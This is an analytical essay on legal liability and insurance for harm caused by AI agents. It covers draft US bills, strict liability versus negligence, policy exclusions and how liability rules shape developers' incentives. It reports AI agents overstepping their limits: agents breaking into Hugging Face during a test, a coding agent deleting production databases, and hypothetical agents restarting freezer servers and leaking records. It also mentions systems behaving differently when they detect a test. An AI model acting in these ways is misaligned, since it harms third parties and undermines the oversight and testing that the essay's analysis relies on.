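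According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Such a rule would avoid most of the arguments in a negligence or product claim. The electrician would not have to show that anyone could have predicted the robot's short cut or that a safer design existed. The developer's statement that it never wanted the robot on the walkway offers some defence under other rules, but here it would help to prove the claim by showing that the action was unintended.

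Much would still depend on the definitions. If the robot's developer did not intend the short cut but a warehouse manager told the robot to ignore the markings, a court would need to know whose intention matters. "Third parties" would presumably include the electrician and Hugging Face, but might not include a customer, such as the man whose agent agreed to pay for a sponsorship in Davos while he slept.

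Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors also describe the bill as a floor that states may build on.

Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative from Massachusetts, had published a narrower draft on 7 October, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act (Targeted News Service). The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers over harm done by the developers' AI agents, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

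Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have proposed civil and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Their proposal would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*).

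This is much weaker than strict liability. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known, serious risk, so it is harder to prove than ordinary carelessness. The electrician would do better with a negligence claim. Hugging Face might benefit more, if the bill lets hacking victims recover money that they could not recover under negligence law.

### Would strict liability discourage useful systems?

A company that has to pay for every injury may decide not to sell a system that would have done more good than harm. Suppose forklifts in a warehouse injure ten visitors a year, and a driver is at fault in four of those cases. The warehouse company pays only for those four, which at $100,000 an injury comes to $400,000. Robots would injure only six visitors, but under strict liability the company would pay for all six, or $600,000. It might therefore keep its forklifts, which would injure four more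 people a year than the robots.

The example supports applying the same rule to forklifts and robots more than it supports leaving robots under negligence. Under the forklift rule, six of the ten victims pay for their own injuries, which makes forklifts look cheaper than they are. Employers in the United States already compensate their own workers for most injuries regardless of fault, and this has not stopped warehouses from hiring people.

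The objection is stronger for systems that mostly benefit people who never pay for them, such as a free model that helps doctors in poor countries. It is also stronger for small developers, because one large claim could bankrupt them. A legislature could respond by applying strict liability only to the most capable systems or the most serious injuries. The common usage requirement already limits strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities in a similar way. American courts generally decline to hold motorists strictly liable for crashes, partly because nearly everybody drives.

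### Which firm should pay?

Eastland (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that a model's behaviour depends on both the company that trained it and the customer that deployed it. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Eastland that it "remains unsettled" whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share the responsibility.

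The older rules differ on who is liable. An animal's keeper is its owner or whoever possesses it, so by analogy the warehouse company that leases the robot might be liable along with the robot's owner. Nuclear law holds the reactor's operator liable, and the operator is also closer to an AI system's deployer than to its developer. The reactor's manufacturer is largely protected from liability.

The law on borrowed employees supports holding the developer liable. In *Mersey Docks v Coggins & Griffith* (1946), a harbour authority hired out a crane with its driver to a firm of stevedores, and the driver carelessly injured a man. The stevedores told the driver which cargo to move, but the authority kept control over how he worked the crane, so the House of Lords held the authority liable. The warehouse company similarly tells the robot which box to fetch, but the developer's training determines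 how the robot reaches it.

There are also practical reasons to hold the developer liable. The American nuclear industry had a limited number of operators, and they had the money to insure themselves. In AI, the wealthy and easily identified firms are mostly developers, while their customers include small businesses such as dentists and corner shops. A developer can also correct a fault in every copy of its model, whereas a customer can make changes only in its own business.

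However, a developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) may not know who is running the model or how they have retrained it. A rule that makes the developer pay would need an exception for harm caused by changes outside the developer's control. Otherwise, the rule would end most free release of models.

The British rule for vehicles suggests a sensible compromise, in which one party that is easy to find pays the victim and the firms then argue about who was responsible. The injured electrician would not have to work out which of two companies caused the short cut. If the developer paid first, it could recover a share from a warehouse company that had watched robots cross the walkway for weeks and done nothing.

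### Is negligence enough?

The Trump administration prefers to rely on existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, argue that current liability laws would work better than new rules, according to Eastland. Legal experts told her those laws may not be strong enough. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce is fairly optimistic about English negligence law.

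Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, made the best-known argument for requiring negligence in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990). A tank car had leaked a toxic chemical at a rail yard near Chicago, and the railway wanted the manufacturer that shipped the chemical to pay for the clean-up, whether or not it had been careless. Posner refused to impose this strict liability. He reasoned that such cars do not leak if people maintain them properly, so the threat of a negligence claim was enough to prevent leaks. He reserved strict liability for dangers that care could not remove, such as an early balloon that might land in anyone's garden.

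By Posner's reasoning, negligence law should deal adequately with harm from a missing sensor or a monitoring system that nobody switched on. It is poorly suited to cases where an agent causes harm even though its developer tested, restricted and monitored it as well as anyone knows how. The victim then gets no compensation under negligence law, although the developer chose to run the risk and earned the revenue.

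Careless training is also hard to prove, because the developer holds the records. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators in September that the common law is "flexible and adaptable enough" to apply old principles to new situations. Roll Call reports that he nevertheless urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable.

European politicians are having a similar argument. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps left by the withdrawn AI Liability Directive. The programme also covers harm during testing and before a system goes on sale, which is when the Hugging Face break-in happened.

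Removing the need to prove carelessness would not be enough to give a claim to a company like Hugging Face, the best-known victim of an AI agent so far. The American rules on wild animals and abnormally dangerous activities cover physical harm, and the British rule for vehicles covers injury and damage to property. None of these rules would help a company that has lost confidential data and staff time. To help such a company, a new statute would have to list financial loss among the harms it covers.

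## Do today's insurance policies cover harm by AI agents?

If a statute let a company like Hugging Face claim for financial loss, the company would still have to collect the money, and a small developer may have little to pay with apart from its insurance. Insurers drafted most business policies before AI agents existed, so many neither mention AI nor exclude it. The industry calls this "silent" cover. If a loss meets the policy's ordinary conditions, the insurer has to pay, even though it never priced the risk.

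Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, think the vast majority of the risk from AI agents falls under silent cover. Rosanes (2026), in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, reports their figure as more than 90 per cent. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI agents and would gain if businesses stopped trusting their old policies. However, many of the co-authors work elsewhere, some at large conventional insurers.

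Insurers had the same trouble with hacking. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, note that the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 led to claims under policies that weren't written with cyberattacks in mind. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, then began requiring its members to state explicitly whether their policies covered such losses. Leung and colleagues think the problem is harder to solve for AI, because AI can be the cause of a loss, the tool somebody used, the product that failed, or just part of the background.

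### One incident under several policies

In September 2026 the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM described four kinds of AI loss, including a data breach and a defective output that harms a third party. They wrote that each would involve different policies, but Hinton (2026) points out in *One AI Failure, Four Policies* that they did not say which policy would cover which loss.

Suppose a software firm sells an agent that finds and repairs weaknesses in computer networks, and a cold-storage warehouse gives it access. To confirm that a weakness is real, the agent exploits it, reaches the server that controls the freezers and restarts it. The freezers stay off overnight, and $300,000 of a supermarket's food spoils. The agent also copies customer records to a public web page. The warehouse company spends $100,000 investigating the leak and informing customers, and loses $200,000 in trade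 while it is closed. The warehouse company and the supermarket both sue the software firm.

Four types of policy might respond. The table draws on a survey of the market by Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*.

| Policy | What has to happen | Loss it normally covers |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | An accident | Injury to people and damage to physical property |
| Technology errors and omissions | A wrongful act, such as a careless mistake in a service the insured sells | Customers' financial losses |
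| Cyber | A security breach or a similar event | The insured's own costs and lost income, and claims over exposed data |
| AI liability | An AI system's error or poor performance | Varies by product |

The spoiled food is damaged physical property, so the software firm would claim on its general liability policy. The dispute would be over whether there was an accident. In California, the insurer could argue that the firm deliberately built an agent to exploit weaknesses and that the agent exploited one. But *Beyond Privacy and Regulation*, by SDV, a law firm that represents policyholders, argues that harm from automated output would probably be unexpected from the standpoint of the company using the AI.

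The general liability policy would cover much less of the warehouse company's other losses. The standard form does not treat electronic data as tangible property, so a company that loses only data has no property damage to claim for. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) describes a real case in which a coding agent deleted PocketOS Software's production databases in April 2026.

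A technology errors and omissions policy, which covers mistakes in a firm's technical work, does not require an accident. It is meant for losses like the warehouse company's lost trade. But SDV reports that these policies generally exclude injury and property damage, which would rule out cover for the food. If the general liability insurer refuses to pay for the food because there was no accident, and the errors and omissions insurer refuses because food is property, the software firm has no cover for its largest loss despite having paid two premiums.

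This type of policy also normally covers work for customers. OpenAI was running its own test when its agents broke into Hugging Face, which was not a customer, so an insurer could argue that no insured service was involved.

### Does an AI agent count as an attacker?

The warehouse company could claim its own costs on its cyber policy, if it has one, but such policies usually require a security breach. The insurers who wrote them were thinking of a criminal breaking in or a dishonest employee stealing data. The agent was neither, and the warehouse company had given it access to the network.

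Cyber insurers have not settled this question. In August 2026, Reuters interviewed eight executives at major companies, as well as analysts, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had attacked other companies' systems. According to the Reuters report, carried in Claims Journal as *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), companies were trying to decide whether an autonomous AI system fits the usual policy definition of an attacker. MSIG, QBE and Beazley were among the insurers reviewing their policy wording.

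Karthik Ramakrishnan, who runs the AI insurer Armilla, told Reuters that cyber policies would "absolutely" cover some losses caused by agents. He thought cases with no conventional attacker, and perhaps no unauthorised use of a password, were harder. Reuters gave the example of a repair agent that exploits a weakness and exposes data, as happens in the cold-storage warehouse.

QBE's head of cyber, Serene Davis, said that if an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident, the policy still covers the resulting losses. That would help the warehouse company with the leaked records, since a leak is a conventional incident whatever causes it. It would help less with the freezers, because restarting a server is a normal task for a repair agent.

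Coverage under a cyber policy may depend on which systems the agent had permission to use. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a criminal case, a police officer was paid to search a database for a private purpose. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded "authorized access" under the federal computer crime statute, because he was entitled to use that database. A cyber policy has its own definitions, but an insurer could apply the same reasoning. If the warehouse company gave the agent an administrator's password to everything, the agent arguably had permission to use every system it entered. If the freezer server was off limits, there was a breach. A company that restricted its agent's access would therefore have a better claim than one that did not.

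Many cyber insurers also sell an extension for "system failure", which covers income lost in an unplanned outage that wasn't caused by an attack. With that extension, the warehouse company might recover its lost income without having to claim that the agent was an attacker.

Most of the insurers Reuters spoke to were clarifying existing wording instead of adding exclusions, and Beazley said it was developing new cover. But executives also described discussions about excluding some losses. One possible exclusion is for losses from an agent that acts as designed and makes a costly decision, which some insurers may classify as a non-cyber event. The insured would be in a weaker position if its system had worked than if it had malfunctioned, as in the dispute between Meta and its insurers.

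### The standard exclusions

General liability insurers have moved faster. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, drafts the standard forms that most American insurers use. In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reproduces all three:

- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation.
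- CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from separate policies for products and completed work.

Each form applies to harm "arising out of" generative AI. The forms define generative AI as "a machine-based learning system or model" that is trained on data and can create content or responses, including text, images and code.

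Joe Lam, a Verisk vice president who helped write the exclusions, argues in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) that without a way to exclude a new risk, underwriters "might just walk away" from a customer. In July he did not know how many insurers had adopted the exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes, expected most types of policy to have some AI exclusion soon, though she thought some insurers would prefer to charge extra for the risk. There was no leading court decision on what the exclusions mean.

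The insurer W. R. Berkley has a broader exclusion, which applies to claims over "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence", according to National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*. Berkley intended it for errors and omissions policies and for policies that protect directors and the managers of benefit plans. The exclusion is not limited to generative AI, and Insurance Journal reports that it extends to a company's failure to notice that someone else's material came from AI.

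If the software firm had CG 40 47 on its general liability policy and Berkley's exclusion on its errors and omissions policy, probably neither policy would cover the food or the lost trade. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* calls this "gap risk". Insurers are narrowing each type of policy separately, so a business can hold several and still have no cover for a loss. The law firm adds that the change may be made in a revised definition that a customer renewing a policy would easily miss.

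### How far does "arising out of" reach?

American courts usually read "arising out of" broadly, even in an exclusion. In *Taurus Holdings v. U.S. Fidelity* (2005), cities and other public bodies had sued gun makers over the cost of gun violence. The makers' policies excluded injury arising out of their products, and the Florida Supreme Court held that the exclusion applied. The exclusion required some causal connection between the guns and the injuries, but the guns did not have to be the legal cause.

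On that approach, the spoiled food clearly arose out of the agent. *What construction companies should know*, by the insurance broker Gallagher, warns that the exclusion may apply even when AI is only one contributing factor. Suppose a simple robot with no generative model hits the electrician on the walkway, and a manager had used a chatbot to plan where to put the warning signs. An insurer could argue that the broken leg arose partly out of generative AI. Many businesses now use chatbots for routine paperwork, so an exclusion this broad would remove much of the cover they think they are buying.

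California has a rule that may limit the effect of policy exclusions. In *State Farm v. Partridge* (1973), a man had filed down the trigger mechanism of his pistol so that it fired at a light touch. While he was driving off-road to hunt rabbits, he hit a bump, and the pistol went off and paralysed a passenger. His home insurance excluded injuries arising out of the use of a car. The California Supreme Court held that the insurer still had to pay, because filing the trigger was a careless act independent of his driving.

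A warehouse company could rely on *Partridge* if it had failed to put a barrier beside the walkway, because that would have been careless even if people had been driving forklifts there. A failure to monitor the robot is harder to separate from the AI, because it would have hurt nobody if the robot had kept to its route.

A developer could also argue from ISO's drafting that careless supervision of an AI system remains insured. The same batch of forms included an assault and battery exclusion that also lists careless hiring, training, supervision and monitoring of the attacker. That exclusion would probably have left an employer like Ledesma & Meyer, the building company whose supervisor allegedly abused a pupil, without cover. The AI exclusions contain no such list, although a court following *Taurus* might think one unnecessary.

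### Do the exclusions catch what an agent does?

An insurer has a strong case that CG 40 47, an exclusion for generative AI, applies to an agent's actions. The form's definition of generative AI requires only that the system be able to create content, and an agent built on a language model has that ability whether or not its text did the harm. The repair agent also controls the freezer server by writing commands, which are a form of code. Cohen Seglias' *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion*, a law firm's note for the construction industry, describes the exclusion as one for claims arising from generative AI outputs, which makes it sound limited to harms like defamatory text and faulty drawings.

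It is less clear whether the exclusion applies to the warehouse robot. If the developer trained a small model only to choose routes and turn wheels, its output is movement. An insurer could call a movement a "response", but the examples in the definition are all things that people read, watch, hear or run on a computer. Courts normally resolve real ambiguity in an exclusion against the insurer, so the developer would have a good chance of being covered. If the developer had built the robot's controls on a general-purpose model that can also write text, the exclusion would probably apply to the same collision, so the electrician's chance of being paid could depend on an engineering choice unrelated to safety.

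### Insurance written for AI

Some insurers now sell policies specifically for AI. In The Star's *Who covers AI business blunders?*, Phil Dawson of Armilla described a commercial property firm that tried to insure its AI agent as a regular employee but had to take out a special policy instead.

Armilla's Lloyd's-backed product covers liability for damage caused by an AI system's underperformance, serious errors or invented output. A claim does not require a hack. Armilla tests a customer's models before agreeing to cover them, and it avoids medical diagnostics and mental health applications. Zhu observes that the full wording of such policies is hard for the public to find, and that the market has little capacity and few past claims to go by. A business therefore cannot judge from the advertising how much an AI policy would pay or what it leaves out.

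Mosaic, another insurer, sells a different kind of cover with the reinsurer Munich Re. It pays when a model's measured performance falls below an agreed threshold, for example if a fraud detector misses too many frauds. The cover has no accident test, because it pays regardless of why the model failed or what anyone expected. This suits a bank that wants to be paid quickly. It would not help the electrician whose leg the robot broke, because the robot may still have been filling orders well that day.

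The insurer Chaucer has combined its cyber and technology policies with Armilla's AI cover in a package called Vanguard AI, which sets out in advance how to divide a loss among the three. That would spare the software firm some of the argument over which policy pays, though the parties would still need to check whether the package covers spoiled food. For small businesses that only use AI, the insurer HSB offers an add-on to existing policies that covers lawsuits over injury, damage or advertising.

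Zhu's paper, published in June 2026, includes model clauses that insurers could adopt. The central clause would cover an "AI Failure Event", defined as an "unintended" output, decision or action that "materially departs from intended performance" and causes a covered loss. This largely restates the accident test, because the insurer and the developer could still argue about what the robot was supposed to do. The clause improves on the California test in one respect, because coverage would depend on whether the system's action was unintended, regardless of whether the company designed the system deliberately.

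Other clauses in the paper would require the insured to keep logs, have a person confirm important transactions, and tell the insurer when an agent gains new powers. A separate limit for AI losses would prevent those losses from using up the cyber cover. Cover for injury and property damage would be optional, usually with a lower limit.

One clause could defeat the purpose of the policy by covering only listed AI systems performing listed functions with their approved tools and permissions. Zhu reasonably wants to prevent a customer from insuring a harmless assistant and then turning it into something much riskier. But agents often do harm by using a tool or a password that nobody approved. The agents that broke into Hugging Face would have been outside their approved permissions as soon as they left the test. A better clause would hold the customer to the permissions it had granted and still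 cover an agent that exceeded them.

### Why accidents can still be hard to insure

An insurer that covers AI agents has another problem, largely separate from the meaning of "accident". Leung and colleagues list six conditions for insuring a risk, including that losses happen by chance and that they happen independently of one another. Independence allows an insurer with many customers to predict how much it will pay in total.

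Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, and each has a 1 per cent chance each year of an AI failure that costs $100,000. The insurer should expect 100 claims a year, totalling $10 million. If the failures are independent, the number of claims will be between about 80 and 120 in 19 years out of 20. The insurer can charge each customer $1,200 a year, collect $12 million, and cover its claims almost every year.

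Now suppose all 10,000 customers use the same model, and the only danger is a 1 per cent chance each year of a hidden fault that affects all of them at once. The average cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and owes $1 billion in a bad one, which is more than 80 years of premiums. A bad year bankrupts the insurer, even though each loss is as unexpected to the customer as before and may still count as an accident.

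The real market is somewhere in between. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies provide the models behind more than 80 per cent of deployments. If they shared that 80 per cent equally, a fault at one of them would affect about 2,700 of the 10,000 customers and cost $270 million, or more than 22 years of premiums. Insurers limit their losses from earthquakes by covering buildings in different places, but covering customers in different places does not limit losses from a model that runs everywhere.

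Similar losses can come from a single customer. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, gives the example of a badly calibrated AI camera on a production line, which could pass thousands of defective products before anyone noticed. How much the insurer pays then depends on whether the policy treats this as one event or thousands. Suppose 2,000 people each claim $50,000, and the manufacturer has to pay the first $100,000 of every event itself. The insurer pays nothing if each claim is a separate event, but if they all count as one, the total is $100 million and the insurer pays up to its limit. Trout and colleagues want policies to specify when claims count as one event, which would cost little and avoid expensive disputes.

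They also recommend that insurers exclude losses they cannot yet bear, such as those from a failure at the company that supplied the model. Verisk's Jenny Soubra told Reuters that some insurers were already discussing exclusions for events in which one model contributes to losses at many organisations. Zhu would have insurers offer some of this cover, but only for listed models and with a waiting period and a low limit. Insurers would also track which customers depend on the same supplier and pass a fixed share of premiums and losses to reinsurers, to keep their combined losses manageable. The price would depend mainly on what an agent has permission to do, such as move money or control machinery.

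Zhu's approach seems better for customers, because a business that builds on somebody else's model can do little about the model's hidden faults and has good reason to insure against them. But it only works if an insurer can track its exposure, and a customer may not know which model its software uses. For the largest disasters, Trout and colleagues suggest supplementing ordinary insurance with a fund shared by the leading developers, bonds whose investors lose money if a catastrophe happens, and government support. Until such measures exist, a person injured by a fault in a widely used model may find that the policy excludes the loss even though it counts as an accident.

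## How does the classification change developers' incentives for safety?

When a court decides that a harm was not an accident, the developer loses its insurance money and has to pay the victim itself. That risk can make developers more careful or less careful, depending mainly on how much money they have and how their insurers set the premium.

### The value of a precaution

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, helped to develop the standard economic account of liability. In this account, a firm that must pay for harm decides how much care to take, such as how thoroughly to test a system, and how much of the activity to carry on, such as how many customers to supply. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) applies the account to "judgment-proof" firms, which cannot pay in full for the harm they cause.

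Suppose a developer's system has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm to other people. Better monitoring would cost $3 million a year and cut the chance to 0.5 per cent. The expected harm would fall from $10 million a year to $5 million, so the monitoring is worth buying. Whether the developer buys it depends on how much of that $5 million the developer would save.

| The developer's position | Its yearly saving from monitoring | Does it spend the $3 million? |
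|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, ample assets, no insurance | $5 million | Yes |
| Strict liability, $400 million of assets, no insurance | $2 million | No |
| Strict liability, full insurance at a flat premium | Nothing | No |
| Strict liability, full insurance priced on care | $5 million | Yes |
| Negligence, the law requires the monitoring, ample assets | $10 million | Yes |
| Negligence, a court would find the harm unforeseeable | Nothing | No |

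A developer with $400 million in assets cannot lose more than that, however large the disaster. If the chance of losing it all is 1% a year, monitoring that halves this chance saves the developer only $2 million a year on average. If the monitoring costs $3 million a year, a developer under strict liability would need at least $600 million in assets for it to pay for itself.

If an insurer charges the same premium whether or not a developer monitors its system, the developer gains nothing by monitoring. Economists call the resulting loss of caution moral hazard. If the insurer can observe the monitoring and adjust the premium for it, the premium falls from about $10 million to about $5 million, excluding the insurer's own costs and profit.

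Negligence can give the strongest incentive because a developer that takes the required care owes nothing. Judge Learned Hand's formula would require the monitoring, since it costs less than the harm it prevents. A developer could then avoid an expected bill of $10 million a year by monitoring. Shavell showed that negligence also works better than strict liability for some firms that cannot pay damages in full. In this example, monitoring would save the developer with $400 million of assets $4 million a year under negligence, so the developer would buy the monitoring.

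The $10 million figure assumes that a careless developer pays for every disaster. But the monitoring would prevent only half of them, so a claimant may be unable to prove that it would have prevented the one that happened. A developer saves nothing by monitoring if it wins on that point or if the court calls the harm unforeseeable. The way judges describe a robot's short cut across a walkway therefore affects both the electrician's damages and how developers design later robots.

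### Should the developer release the system at all?

Even with the monitoring, the system costs society $8 million a year, made up of $3 million for monitoring and $5 million in expected harm. If it earns $6 million a year before those costs and has no wider benefits, the developer should not release it.

Under strict liability, a rich developer would keep the system off the market. Under negligence, it would buy the monitoring, owe nothing for the remaining harm and make $3 million a year. A developer with only $400 million of assets would release the system without monitoring under strict liability. It would expect to pay $4 million a year in damages and keep $2 million, although the system's expected harm would be $10 million a year.

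The model leaves out some costs of strict liability. Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, points out that many injured people already have their own insurance, such as health insurance. Customers who pay for the developer's liability insurance through higher prices are partly paying twice for the same protection. Geistfeld argues that strict liability could reduce accidents and still leave people worse off if the extra insurance cost more than the added safety was worth.

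### When losing cover makes a developer safer

Suppose a strictly liable, fully insured developer learns that courts in its state will not treat such harm as an accident, so its insurance will not cover it. If the developer is rich and its insurer charged a flat premium, monitoring now saves it $5 million, up from nothing. It buys the monitoring and can still pay any victims. Insurance lawyers who defend a narrow meaning of "accident" could fairly cite this result.

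If the developer has only $400 million and its insurer had accurately adjusted its premium for the care it took, its saving from monitoring falls from $5 million to $2 million. The developer then stops monitoring, which doubles the chance of a disaster. If one happens, at least $600 million of the victims' losses goes unpaid.

A rich developer with well-priced insurance has the same $5 million incentive to monitor its system with or without cover. For a poor developer that paid a flat premium, losing cover raises the amount it saves by monitoring from nothing to $2 million, still less than the monitoring costs. Its system stays as dangerous as before, but the victims lose the insurance money. So losing cover leads to more monitoring only when the developer is rich and its insurance was badly priced.

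Even this benefit requires the developer to know the rule in advance. If a rich developer with a flat premium thinks there is an even chance that a court will refuse cover, it expects monitoring to save it $2.5 million, which is too little to justify monitoring. The chance of refusal would have to be at least 60 per cent. While the meaning of "accident" remains unsettled in California, a developer may take too little care because it hopes its insurer will pay, and then discover that it has no cover. A clear exclusion in the policy would give a better incentive, because managers could read it before deciding what to spend on safety.

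Under California's distinction between slips and decisions, a developer that forgets to install monitoring is more likely to be covered than one that considers it and decides against it. Managers could respond by installing monitoring or by preventing staff from discussing it.

### Why a poorer firm may not insure itself

A developer with $400 million of assets has little reason to buy full cover voluntarily. The monitoring, plus a fair premium with it in place, would cost $8 million a year. Without either, the developer expects to lose $4 million a year. Much of the premium would protect victims from the developer's bankruptcy, and the developer gains nothing from that protection.

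In Shavell's model, a risk-averse firm buys no cover if its assets are below a certain level, and a risk-neutral firm buys none if its assets are smaller than the harm. Real developers buy some insurance, partly because their customers require it. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes general liability and cyber policies as practically a prerequisite for selling to large businesses. However, a customer's contract may require far less than $1 billion of cover.

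A legislature could make full insurance compulsory. The developer would then have to count the whole expected harm when deciding whether to release a system, and victims could collect from the insurer. How the requirement affects the developer's care depends on what the insurer can observe. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company with $200 million of assets that must buy a $1 billion policy for its nuclear plant. If the insurer cannot tell how well the company trains its operators, the company may train them less well than if its own $200 million were at stake.

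*Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell 2005) compares compulsory insurance with requiring firms to own a minimum amount of assets. An asset requirement can work better when insurers cannot observe how much care firms take, but it may exclude useful small firms. In an example from the earlier paper, a chemical plant could do several million dollars of damage, but the expected harm is about $100,000. A rule requiring $2 million of assets would exclude an owner who was willing to pay the $100,000. For AI, an asset requirement would favour companies that are already large.

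Some evidence suggests that compulsory insurance can work. Trout cites research by the economist Judson Boomhower on Texas, which introduced an insurance requirement that made it harder for oil and gas producers to escape clean-up costs through bankruptcy. Small producers' environmental record improved and their output fell, so the requirement seems to have affected both how carefully they operated and how much they produced.

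### Can insurers act as private regulators?

Compulsory insurance is most attractive if insurers make their customers safer. In the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that insurers sometimes control conduct better than governments do, because they have better information and competition pushes them to find precautions that cost less than the losses they prevent. Baker and Swedloff's *Regulation by Liability Insurance* identifies seven ways liability insurers behave like regulators, including pricing by risk, advising customers on preventing losses and funding research. Mukherjee and Chang expect AI insurers to audit systems and to refuse cover, or charge prohibitive prices, for demonstrably unsafe designs.

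Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, reply that people had the same hopes for cyber insurance. In October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss expanding that market, expecting insurers to identify good security practices and reward them with lower premiums. The market grew, but most insurers still set premiums by a company's revenue and industry. They had customers fill in long questionnaires, which could show that a company used two-step logins but not that it had forgotten to turn them on for some old accounts.

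Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) report in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that insurers also failed to anticipate a rise in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, which led them to double or triple premiums for many customers. Insurers often could not learn from their own claims. The lawyers they supplied after a breach sometimes preferred not to record which safeguards had been in place, because a claimant might use the record in court. Leaving out this information reduces what the insurer pays but does not prevent the next breach.

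Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, answers that cyber insurers have improved. Some now scan customers' systems continuously, and insurers broadly agree on requiring certain controls, including two-step logins. An insurer that cannot calculate the right discount for monitoring can still refuse to cover a developer that does no monitoring. But the insurer has to know which safeguards work, and Schwarcz and Wolff see little agreement on which ones work for AI.

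Trout, who works for an AI insurer, also argues that crude premiums are useful because they rise with the size of a business, which discourages excessive risky activity. The $1 billion example supports this only in part. If an insurer cannot see whether a developer monitors its system, it charges every developer about $10 million for a system of this kind. A developer that would earn $6 million from the system rightly keeps it off the market. One that would earn $9 million also keeps it off the market, although the system would have been worth releasing with monitoring. One that would earn $12 million releases it without monitoring.

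Results from other kinds of insurance are mixed. According to Trout, a 2004 study by Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found strong evidence that car insurance causes moral hazard, but a later study found that drivers who let insurers monitor them in return for possible discounts became 30 per cent safer. These drivers were already safer than others before they were monitored. Trout also credits insurers with helping to halve American workplace injury rates between 1926 and 1945, after states had made employers pay for injuries regardless of fault. Machinery and working practices also changed a great deal in those years, so it is hard to say how much of the fall was due to insurance.

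Underground fuel tanks in Michigan provide a clearer comparison. A state fund had paid for cleaning up leaks without charging owners according to their risk. When the state closed the fund, owners had to turn to private insurance priced by risk, and leaks fell by more than 20 per cent (Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White, 2011). The two systems closely resemble the flat and care-based premiums in the table.

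An insurer can check that a warehouse robot has a sensor as easily as it can check a tank's age and construction, but it is harder to check whether training has left the robot with a tendency to take short cuts. Trout points out that testing an AI system is much cheaper than testing a nuclear plant to destruction, but a test is less informative if the system behaves differently when it detects one. Insurers may also be overconfident about their customers. Trout and colleagues report that nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses in another survey said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

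Competition also limits what an insurer will spend on prevention. Trout agrees with the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz that an insurer may pay to make a customer safer and then lose that customer to a competitor with a lower premium. Abraham and Schwarcz doubt that insurers usually do much more than limit the carelessness that insurance itself causes. Trout thinks insurers can do more where firms were already taking too little care, and believes this is true of AI developers.

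Insurance can encourage safety only if the law makes somebody liable for the harm. The Institute for Law & AI makes this objection in its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), responding to the suggestion that insurance alone would make AI companies bear the costs they cause. If courts treat a type of harm as unforeseeable, a developer has no negligence liability to insure, and its insurer has no reason to ask about monitoring.

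### Punitive damages for near misses

Some disasters would cause more damage than a developer could pay for with its assets and insurance combined. Beyond that point, the developer pays nothing extra for a larger disaster. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, Gabriel Weil, who wants courts to apply strict liability to advanced AI, gives the example of a system that kills a million people. Ordinary damages cannot adequately deter such a disaster, so Weil proposes punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation.

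Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, recommend expanding punitive damages to deal with catastrophic risks that nobody can insure, including after "near misses", in which a system does limited harm but could easily have done vastly more. The developer would pay for the harm and for having risked the larger disaster.

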